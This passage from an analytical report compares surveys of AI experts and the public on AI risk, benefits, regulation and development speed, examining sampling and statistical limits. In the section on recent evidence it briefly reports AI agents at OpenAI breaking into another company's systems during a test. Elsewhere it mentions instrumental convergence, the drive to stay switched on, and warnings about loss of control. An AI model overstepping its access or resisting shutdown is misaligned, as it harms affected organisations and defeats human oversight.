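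### Seeing less risk, or minding it less

Brauner and colleagues designed their survey to separate judgements of how risky AI is from judgements of whether it is worth having, since people who agree about the risk can still disagree about the value. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or become, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each respondent rated a random 15 of them on how likely they were within ten years, how risky for the respondent personally, how useful, and how good or bad overall. The next table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

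| Rating | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risky | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Useful | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Good overall | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The experts were less negative than the public, but they were not enthusiastic. Their overall rating differed from zero by so little that chance could explain it.

Perceived risk also had less to do with the experts' overall judgement. Among the public, the correlation between how risky people found AI and how good they thought it was overall was −0.75, where −1 would mean that one rating perfectly predicted the other in reverse. Among experts it was −0.42. To find out how much risk mattered on its own, Brauner and colleagues fitted a formula for each group that predicts a person's overall judgement from her ratings of risk and benefit. On the scale in the table, the formulas are:

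- Public: overall judgement = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit
- Experts: overall judgement = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

If two members of the public find AI equally useful but the second rates it 10 points riskier, the formula predicts that the second person's overall judgement will be 3.6 points lower. Between two experts, the same difference in perceived risk predicts a gap of only 2 points.

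There are at least two explanations. Experts may care less about risk, or they may be better at judging risk and benefit separately, so that they can call an application dangerous and still think it worth having. Some of the evidence favours the second explanation. People who found AI riskier also tended to find it less useful, but this tendency was much stronger among the public (correlation −0.64) than among experts (−0.30). Some members of the public may base both ratings on a general feeling about AI.

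Experts are more favourable to AI than the public because they see less risk and more benefit, not because they give risk less weight when combining the two. Putting the experts' average ratings of risk and benefit into the public's formula gives an overall judgement of about zero, slightly better than the experts' own −4. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' formula gives about −20, almost the same as the public's own judgement.

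That matters for the epistocratic argument because learning about AI could plausibly change how much risk someone sees in it, while how much risk she should tolerate is partly a question of values. But the formulas describe patterns and don't establish causes. An expert who already liked AI might see less risk in it for that reason. The experts were also a convenience sample, and they answered in English while the public answered in German.

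### Whether to regulate

Pew asked people whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts chose "not far enough". Another 16% of adults and 21% of experts were unsure, according to *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the same report. That leaves at most about a quarter of either group worried mainly about too much regulation.

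O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had also found little difference three years earlier. On a five-point scale, their students and the public differed by only 0.02 points on whether the government should regulate AI, which could easily be due to chance. The students were slightly more supportive, by 0.28 points, of the vaguer idea that someone should "carefully manage" it. In MITRE's survey, the experts were more supportive of regulation too, with 91% of them and 82% of the public agreeing that AI should be regulated to protect consumers.

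The MITRE figures deserve the least weight of the three. The tech experts agreed more often than the public with all eight published statements, including that AI is safe and secure (66% against 48%), so they may just have been more willing to agree, or more likely to have an opinion at all. Public agreement that AI is safe and secure also soon fell, to 39% of adults by July 2023, according to MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023).

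Dreksler and colleagues instead found a wide gap, with 66% of the public but only 41% of AI researchers agreeing with immediate regulation. However, their survey asked about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that can perceive and feel, for example by experiencing pleasure or pain. The statements below all refer to such systems, although the one on safeguards did not specify the risks.

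| Statement | Public who agree | Researchers who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should begin putting safeguards in place now | 85% | 68% |
| Governments should regulate immediately | 66% | 41% |
| These systems are more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% | 46% |
| Developers should never choose to build them | 41% | 17% |

The two groups mostly agreed about when such systems would arrive. Half of each group thought they would more likely than not exist by 2050. Few in either group thought they existed already, and the median probability given was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. So different forecasts cannot explain why support for immediate regulation was 25 points higher among the public. Different views of the danger might explain some of the gap. Researchers may also know more about the burdens regulation would place on them, or see little point in regulating something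 that doesn't exist.

Researchers and the public differed little on whether governments should ever act. 78% of researchers and 70% of the public disagreed with the statement that governments should *never* regulate these systems. The public looked keener than researchers on regulation when the statement supported it, but not when the statement opposed it. Agreement bias may explain this pattern, but the bias can't have been overwhelming, because only 31% of the public agreed with a government ban.

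The surveys are easier to reconcile if experts and the public agree on the direction of regulation but not on its strength. Pew's question does not specify how far is far enough, so a researcher who wants companies to publish their safety tests and a retiree who wants the government to license every new model could both answer "not far enough" and count as agreeing. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the statements described stronger measures, such as never building a system, and fewer researchers agreed with them. Asking both groups about the same list of rules for ordinary AI, from mild to severe, would test this explanation, but none of these six teams did that.

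Voters and machine-learning authors also agree to some extent on who should manage AI risk. More than half of each group told Gruetzemacher and colleagues that international treaties and organisations should manage most of it. About 26% of voters would have left it to the companies, compared with only 15% of the machine-learning authors, who are closer to the industry. The preference for international management may be weaker than it looks, because the option also included non-governmental organisations. Americans were almost exactly indifferent when Lundgren and Tallberg made them choose between national and international rules.

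### How much of the gap comes from who the experts are

Gender confounds the comparison between experts and the public, because most of the experts were men and men are more excited about AI than women. Pew's figures are detailed enough to check how much of the gap gender explains.

Among experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. The figure was 53% for men and 30% for women among experts, and 15% for men and 7% for women in the public. Men made up 74% of the experts Pew surveyed. If the public had the same mix of men and women, its overall figure would be 0.74 × 15 + 0.26 × 7, or about 13%. Gender composition therefore explains about 2 points of the 36-point gap between experts and the public.

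Adjusting the expert sample instead, so that it has equal numbers of men and women, would lower the share of experts who are excited from 47% to about 41 or 42%, which makes gender responsible for 5 or 6 points. The two estimates differ because the gender gap is much wider among experts. Either way, most of the gap between experts and the public remains. Even expert women were twice as likely as men in the general public to be excited.

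Pew also published the public's answers by age and race, so the same calculation is possible for those traits. The estimates would be rough because the age groups do not line up perfectly and the figure for Asian adults covers only English speakers.

| Trait matched to the experts | Public who are more excited than concerned |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Gender | 13% |
| Age | about 15% |
| Race and ethnicity | about 18% |

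Race and ethnicity make more difference than gender, because half of the experts were Asian and 24% of Asian adults in the public were more excited than concerned. If the effects of age, gender, and race and ethnicity added up, they would explain about 12 or 13 points of the 36-point gap. They probably overlap somewhat and so explain less, though being young, male and Asian might also matter more in combination than separately.

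Schooling and income could explain more of the gap between experts and the public. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that better-educated and richer members of the public were more supportive of using AI, and experts are both. The students in their study were also less averse to risk than the public and less suspicious of new technology in general. Adjusting for such differences cannot correct for self-selection into AI careers.

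Confounders can also hide a gap. The Georgia Tech students supported government regulation of AI as much as the public did, but they were more liberal, and liberals in the public were more likely to support regulation. If the students had shared the public's politics, they might have been less supportive than the public. Pew's profile of its experts does not include their party, but the possible effect is small. Among the public, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation than too much. Even if every expert were a Democrat, the fair comparison would be between 56% of experts and 64% of Democrats in the public, and that 8-point gap is still far smaller than the gaps on benefits.

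### Why hope and support for regulation can go together

If people wanted regulation mainly because they expected little good from AI, the experts should oppose it, since they are optimistic. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues examined the link between expected benefits and support for regulation with a structural equation model, which estimates how strongly each factor predicts others along paths the researchers specify in advance. They applied it only to the public because they had too few experts.

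Members of the public who expected AI to benefit them or society were much more supportive of using it, but these expectations had far less to do with whether they wanted it regulated. City dwellers, people with analytical jobs and people with higher incomes were more likely to support both using AI and carefully managing and regulating it. Older and more conservative people were less likely to support either. The model can't prove that expected benefits cause support, because the researchers had to assume the direction of each path. It does show that enthusiasm for AI and support for regulating it can go together.

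Experts and the public differ most on the benefits of AI, and they also differ widely on its effect on jobs, as several large surveys have found. Experts also seem to want faster development than the public does, but the only evidence is a small survey from 2023. The two groups have similar views on whether regulation will fall short, although they may have very different rules in mind. If AI experts had more influence over policy, the speed of development would therefore be the most likely thing to change. There is little sign that they would demand less regulation than the public already expects to get.

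## Differences among AI experts

AI experts disagree so widely that an average of their views can mislead. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The median was 5%. A law that satisfies a researcher who answered 0% would probably seem too weak to one who answered 70%.

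### Where experts work

AI experts at private companies are less skeptical of the industry than those at universities. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

Among university experts, 59% lacked confidence, the same share as in the general public. The small gap between experts overall (55%) and the public on this question therefore comes entirely from experts who work outside universities. If Pew had surveyed equal numbers of experts from universities and companies, only about half would have lacked confidence, and the gap would have been larger.

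Company experts may trust companies more because they have seen careful safety work that outsiders don't see, because a company pays them, or because people who distrust companies stayed in academia. The survey can't separate these explanations. However, company and university experts had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, which is evidence against company experts simply being more trusting people.

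Trust in companies can affect policy preferences, though it isn't one itself. Someone who expects companies to behave responsibly has less reason to want strict rules for them.

Experts' views also differ by gender. In the same survey, 24% of women and 11% of men were more concerned than excited about AI, and 64% of women expected to benefit from it personally, compared with 81% of men. Women were also far more worried about bias and the misuse of data. There is no obvious reason to think that women who publish at AI conferences know less about AI than their male colleagues. The women may work in different subfields and see different problems, or their experience outside work may affect their views more than what they learned at work.

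### Familiarity with safety research

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked experts about their knowledge of both machine learning and safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part.

The experts rated their own familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from safety research, from "never heard of it" to "know it well", but didn't have to define any of them. They also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, most of them based on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews.

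Many of the experts knew little about safety research. Two of the terms matter most for the results:

- Scalable oversight means methods that let humans keep checking AI systems as the systems become more capable than they are. 58% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.
- Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. For this term the figure was 63%.

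By comparison, only 2% were equally unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but this conflicts with the paper's table. The 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 16% must have known a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

Experts who knew the terms "scalable oversight" and "instrumental convergence" were more worried about AI. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Familiarity with that term therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, although Field concludes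 that the link between familiarity and concern is strong.

The next table gives average agreement by occupation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
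| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, while safety researchers answered differently from both. But safety researchers made up only 9.3% of respondents, about ten people at most, and most of them came from a single AI safety fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. Their averages in the table probably come from only seven people, because each is a multiple of one-seventh.

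The seven safety researchers could account for much of the link between familiarity and concern. Their average answer was 1.29, so none of them can have agreed that we can always turn AIs off. About 26 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, and 15% of them, or four people, agreed. If all seven safety researchers were among the 26, then four of the other 19 agreed, or 21%. That is still well below 41%, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance.

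Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But people's views of the technology might explain both their scepticism and their unfamiliarity with the research. In the table, safety researchers were much more likely to think that existing methods can produce AGI. An engineer who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to worry about controlling it or to read about how to do so. She would score low on both concern and familiarity, and reading the papers might not change her mind.

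Field did try to change minds. He assigned each respondent at random to one of four short readings:

- the AI scientist Stuart Russell on alignment
- an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a WIRED article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction, for comparison

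Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the questions that followed, about 22 per reading, and groups that small would reveal only a large effect. The experiment doesn't support the idea that information would make sceptical experts worried, but it is too small to refute it.

All three groups, including the sceptics, tended to reject the statement that safety work wastes time, and 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% called those risks overstated, at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can take a risk seriously and still think that other people exaggerate it.

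The experts disagreed more about how quickly to develop AGI. Most safety researchers wanted it "eventually, but not soon", while industry staff were divided and some wanted it as fast as possible. People who know safety research better may therefore prefer slower development as well as worry more about catastrophe, but a sample of seven is too small to establish either.

### Catastrophe and speed in larger surveys

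AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. The third, the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, had 2,778 respondents. About 68% of them thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction.

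The fourth survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received replies from about 10%.

Researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest number of researchers moving from 5% to 10% could double the median. Across all versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

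AI Impacts also asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic. The answers split almost evenly:

- faster than now: 34%
- the current pace: 29%
- slower than now: 34%

The share who chose "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. Even so, researchers' views were very different from those of Americans in the 2026 AP-NORC poll, where most said AI was developing too fast and few said too slowly. The AI Impacts sample was international and answered almost two years earlier, and the questions differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a third of the researchers wanted to speed up, so it would take a large error to explain the whole gap.

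Researchers who thought AI could end in catastrophe did not always want a slowdown. If about half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome, and only a third preferred a slower pace, then at least roughly one in six saw a risk that large but did not want to slow down. Some may think that a slowdown would do little to reduce the risk, or that AI's benefits are worth the risk. Others may not take their own estimates very seriously. Many more researchers, 72%, supported more research on AI safety.

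These estimates have drawn criticism. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a Scientific American article on the 2023 survey, reports the complaint that focusing on speculative future scenarios distracts from existing problems, including discrimination and threats to privacy. The fourth survey partly supports the critics about priorities. In that survey, 83% of researchers said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said so of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The surveys don't contradict each other, because one measured how likely researchers thought the risk was and the other measured how they ranked it among their concerns.

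Expert surveys are also sensitive to question wording. The researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2042, but their median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. The two questions sound almost equivalent, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main limits of expert surveys, along with the risk that the sample overrepresents people who are optimistic about AI's potential.

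Answers about extinction have been steadier. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of the question in 2023 all produced medians of 5% or 10%, so one oddly worded question is unlikely to explain the result. The estimates could still be inaccurate, because researchers have no past cases of AI-caused extinction to learn from.

Only one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and the response rates for Pew's and Field's expert surveys were about as low. Because the companies that build the most advanced models now publish less at the conferences it recruits from, AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few of their researchers, who would know the most about the newest systems.

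More recent evidence is thin. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, a few months after AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is so small that the margin of error is nearly 10 points, so the result does not show a real change from the 34% in AI Impacts' survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of surveyed researchers favoured slowing or stopping. This is probably the same survey, in which case more than a tenth wanted to stop altogether.

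About 64% of the Cybernews respondents found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad.

### Experts, skilled forecasters and the public

Surveys of AI researchers are based on the assumption that people who know the technology can also predict what it will do. The Forecasting Research Institute tests this by comparing AI experts with "superforecasters", people who have made unusually accurate predictions on many subjects but may not know much about AI.

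IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites an estimate of nearly 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. The estimate comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. AI Impacts' median estimates are somewhat higher, but its main question also covered a permanent loss of human power and set no deadline.

How a study defines a catastrophe can affect its estimates more than who answers. IDM mainly discusses a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. The study counted as a catastrophe any event that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks were each more than 10% likely to cause a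 catastrophe by 2030. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so these estimates are less alarming than they sound beside the figure of 3% in a century.

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a regular panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Its experts include economists and technologists as well as computer scientists, so not all of them build AI. The figures below come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a survey from April and May 2026. In the first two rows, an AI model must succeed at software tasks 80% of the time, and a task's length is the time a human expert would take to complete it.

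| Forecast or opinion | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year when AI can do eight-hour tasks (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task AI can do by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

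The public expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks seven years later than experts did, and to matter less by 2040. The panel rates importance on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

In the panel, the public expects slower AI progress than experts do, which suggests that the public's wish for a slower pace doesn't come from overestimating how fast AI is advancing. The panellists are not the people who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, so the two results might not hold for the same individuals. If ordinary people adopted the experts' forecasts, they would expect both more benefits and faster change, and it isn't clear which would affect their views on speed more.

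The panel also suggests that the gap in optimism between experts and the public depends on which public researchers ask. The share of experts who expect AI to be good for the country is almost the same as in Pew's survey, but the public's share is 42% instead of 17%, so the gap is about 16 points instead of 39. Public opinion has not become more favourable since Pew's survey, so the difference probably comes from the samples or the answer options. The institute's panellists repeatedly answer detailed surveys about AI, and they may have been more interested in it from the start or have learned about it along the way.

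Superforecasters were more optimistic than AI experts or the public about AI's overall effect, and they expected the fastest progress on software tasks. They were also the least worried about its effect on personal relationships. If general forecasting skill counts as knowledge, then superforecasters and AI experts are two knowledgeable groups that differ on some questions about as much as experts and the public do.

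Experts' forecasts have also turned out too low. In an earlier survey of the panel, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published the results. The problems in the test change over time, so later scores could be lower. But the institute says its earlier work also found that experts underestimated progress on benchmarks.

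The public usually expects less progress than experts do, so its forecasts have probably been even less accurate. Experts can know more than the public and still underestimate progress. Their record of forecasting benchmark results provides little direct evidence about catastrophic risk, because a programming score doesn't measure danger. But many researchers in Field's survey set aside the risk because they thought AGI was too far away, and that argument weakens if progress keeps exceeding forecasts.

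### Warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026, several people with experience at leading AI companies warned publicly about what those companies were building. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing to build systems they cannot fully control. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

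Hubinger's 10% estimate is far more alarming than the 10% median in AI Impacts' survey because his covers only extinction within ten years. The surveyed researchers' estimates had no time limit and could include outcomes in which humans survive but are disempowered.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, and said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk.

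These people may know things that university researchers don't, such as how unreleased models behave in tests. But Palisade says its interviewees are not representative. It found them through its own contacts, most who accepted had something to say, and a disproportionate number worked on safety teams. Coxon and Hubinger also chose to speak up, and their statements can't show how many of their colleagues agree. Pew found that company experts trusted AI companies more than university experts did, which suggests that the people who issue warnings are not typical of the industry. However, Pew surveyed experts from all kinds of companies, and did so in 2024. A random sample of employees at the leading laboratories would be much better evidence than Pew's survey or these interviews and statements.

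Insiders' pay could bias them in the other direction. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told the interviewers that people should be suspicious of what she says because the company pays her. Employees who warn that their employer's product could kill everyone are arguing against their financial interest, although some critics suspect that such warnings also advertise the product's power.

Some chief executives now favour a slower pace too. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Irving thought their position did not go far enough. In his view, the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, and any of them could stop on its own.

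## Differences within the public by knowledge and use of AI

Members of the public who know more about AI seem to favor regulating it slightly more than those who know less. Most daily users of AI also appear to want regulation. There is very little evidence on whether knowledge affects how fast people want AI to develop or how much they prioritize catastrophic risk.

When members of the public are compared with each other, salaries and career choices explain much less of any difference than in the paired surveys, because few people in these samples build AI for a living. Age, income, gender and party can still distort the comparison, so several of the studies below use regression, a statistical method that estimates the gap between people who differ in knowledge but are alike on the other traits the survey recorded.

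### Quiz scores and support for regulation

The best evidence on how tested knowledge relates to views on regulation comes from the seven-country survey behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. After the conjoint experiment, respondents answered three factual questions, which tested whether they could identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) as something people fear from AI. Lundgren and Tallberg classed the approximately 23% who got all three right as having high knowledge.

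High scorers agreed more strongly that "AI requires regulation", by 0.26 points on the seven-point scale. This figure adjusts for country, age, gender, education, income, occupation, ideology, trust in government and in technology firms, and how risky respondents thought AI was. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it isn't big. In a second version of the analysis, which counts everyone who answered 5 or more as a supporter, high knowledge would raise support from, say, 70% to about 80%. Several other traits mattered more:

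| Comparison | Difference in support for regulation (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|
| High education against low | 0.66 |
| See AI mainly as a risk, against mainly as an opportunity | 0.63 |
| High income against low | 0.62 |
| Aged 65 or over, against 18 to 34 | 0.60 |
| All three quiz answers right, against the rest | 0.26 |

Careless answers could account for some of the quiz result, since many respondents failed the survey's attention check and the regression did not adjust for it. People who click at random will rarely get all three questions right, and their ratings of regulation will average about 4, well below the overall average of 5.28. If careful respondents averaged 5.5, and the share of random clickers were 17 percentage points higher among low scorers than among high scorers, that alone would produce a gap of 0.26 between the two groups' average ratings. But not everyone who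 failed the attention check was clicking at random, so the true effect of carelessness is probably smaller.

The quiz also measured awareness of AI news more than understanding of AI. A respondent could get full marks without knowing how a language model works. One of the three questions was about a danger of AI, so everyone in the high-knowledge group had heard of at least one reason to regulate it. None of the questions was about existing law, although *Understanding support for AI regulation* notes that the public seems to know little about measures such as the European Union's AI Act.

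In the conjoint experiment, respondents with high and low scores on AI knowledge had similar preferences for safety over innovation. High scorers had a stronger preference for rules written by governments instead of technology firms. However, that comparison doesn't adjust for country, and Chinese respondents favoured government authority far more than respondents elsewhere. If high scorers were more common in China, the pattern could appear even if knowledge made no difference within any country. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned either analysis in advance and describe both as exploratory.

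### Why people who know less may be keener to use AI

Tully and colleagues mostly found that people who understand AI less are more willing to use it, though most people expect the opposite. Before their studies, they asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

The study used two multiple-choice tests. The researchers wrote one, with 25 questions on where companies use AI, how it works and what the rules require. The chatbots Claude and ChatGPT wrote the other, with one question for each of the 17 skills on a published list. The table shows how much each extra correct answer changed people's willingness to use AI.

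| Study | Participants | Outcome and scale | Change per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 American undergraduates | Would use a chatbot for assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Used AI tools in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Prefers AI to a human for five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI (1–7) | −0.04 |
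| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Prefers AI to a human for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 consumers | Prefers AI for tasks that need human traits (1–7) | −0.12 |
| 7 | Same study | Prefers AI for tasks that don't (1–7) | +0.08 |

In Study 4, which used a sample matched to the American population, two people whose scores on the 25-question test differed by ten questions would differ by about one point on the seven-point scale. In Study 3, the link held after adjusting for gender, general knowledge, desire for independence and readiness to adopt new technology. Careless answers can affect this result too, because answering at random lowers test scores and can inflate reported use. But the result for the undergraduates held after Tully and colleagues removed the large share who failed an attention check.

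Study 1 compared 27 countries instead of individuals. Countries with more AI talent were less receptive to AI, but adjusting for the United Nations' index of human development reduced this link by about 40%. The talent score counted things like AI job titles and online programming activity, so it reflects how many specialists a country has and is a poor measure of what ordinary citizens know.

Tully and colleagues attribute the greater interest in using AI among people who know less about it to a sense of magic. Some tasks, such as predicting whether a joke is funny, seem to need human qualities. People who don't know how AI does this may assume that it has a sense of humour, and the awe they feel makes them want to use it. People who know that the system is matching patterns in earlier jokes are less impressed.

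The researchers tested whether seeing AI as magical helps explain why people with lower test scores prefer AI more. They asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Low scorers agreed more, and people who agreed more were keener on AI. But in Study 4, seeing AI as magical accounted for only about a tenth to a third of the link between test scores and preferring AI. The link was much weaker in Study 5, which also measured awe. In that study, seeing AI as magical and then feeling awe could account for at least half of the link.

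Study 7 was a stronger test because it varied the tasks at random. Half the participants considered tasks that need human traits, such as writing an opinionated editorial for a news outlet. The others considered tasks from the same fields that don't, such as checking the outlet's sources. If AI seems magical only when it does something human, low scorers should lose their extra enthusiasm for the second kind of task. They did, and high scorers were more enthusiastic than low scorers about using AI for those tasks. This fits the magic explanation, but knowledgeable people may simply be better at judging which tasks suit AI. None of the seven studies assigned knowledge at random, so they can't show that teaching people about AI would make them less enthusiastic about it.

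Study 5 also asked participants how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, make them lose their humanity, or stop them connecting with each other. Only the first two fears come close to concern about catastrophe. Each extra correct answer out of 17 was associated with 0.09 points less fear on a seven-point scale, so someone with 15 correct answers would be about half a point less fearful than someone with 10. This figure is not adjusted for age, gender or anything else. None of the four fears concerns what governments should do, and a preference about who should write an editorial is not a policy preference either.

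High scorers therefore feared AI less, yet in the seven-country survey they wanted slightly more regulation. That survey's 0.26-point gap holds perceived risk constant, so the overall gap is smaller if knowledge makes people less afraid. It probably doesn't disappear, because high scorers would have to be about 40 percentage points more likely than low scorers to see AI as an opportunity rather than a risk. Tully and colleagues found much smaller differences in fear.

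Knowledgeable people may support regulation for reasons other than fear, as the experts in Pew's survey seem to. The two tests also covered different things, and knowing how AI works may calm people down, while following news about AI may persuade them that it needs rules.

### Degrees, programming and general education

Training is a less direct measure of knowledge than a test, but it is harder to exaggerate than a self-rating. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about their training in a survey published in 2019 by GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Respondents also said how much they supported developing AI and, separately, "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that could do almost all of today's economically relevant tasks better than the median person.

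The regression adjusted for age, gender, race, schooling, employment, party, income and religion. The next table gives the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers vary between people. An asterisk marks a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Trait | Support for developing AI | Support for high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science or programming experience | 0.30 | 0.36 |
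| Computer science or engineering degree | 0.05* | about 0* |
| Four-year college degree, against high school or less | 0.18 | about 0* |
| Male | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Income over $100,000 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

People who had programmed were clearly more supportive of both. A technical degree made no further detectable difference. If knowledge of computing made people favourable, a degree should increase support further, since it usually takes several years of study. The result may instead reflect a liking for technology, because people who enjoy it are more likely to learn to code. But the estimate for degrees is imprecise, and an engineering degree may involve little computing.

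Programming experience mattered most for views on high-level machine intelligence, even after adjusting for general support for AI. College graduates were more favourable than other people towards AI but not towards high-level machine intelligence. Which future technologies informed people appear to want can therefore depend on whether "informed" is defined by general education or technical experience.

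The same survey asked how important it was to manage 13 problems that AI might cause, on a scale from 0 to 3. People with computer science or engineering degrees rated biased hiring algorithms 0.35 points lower than others did. This difference applies only to hiring, which the analysis used as its baseline, although the published table lists it as the general effect of having such a degree. It is therefore weak evidence about regulation as a whole and none about catastrophic risk.

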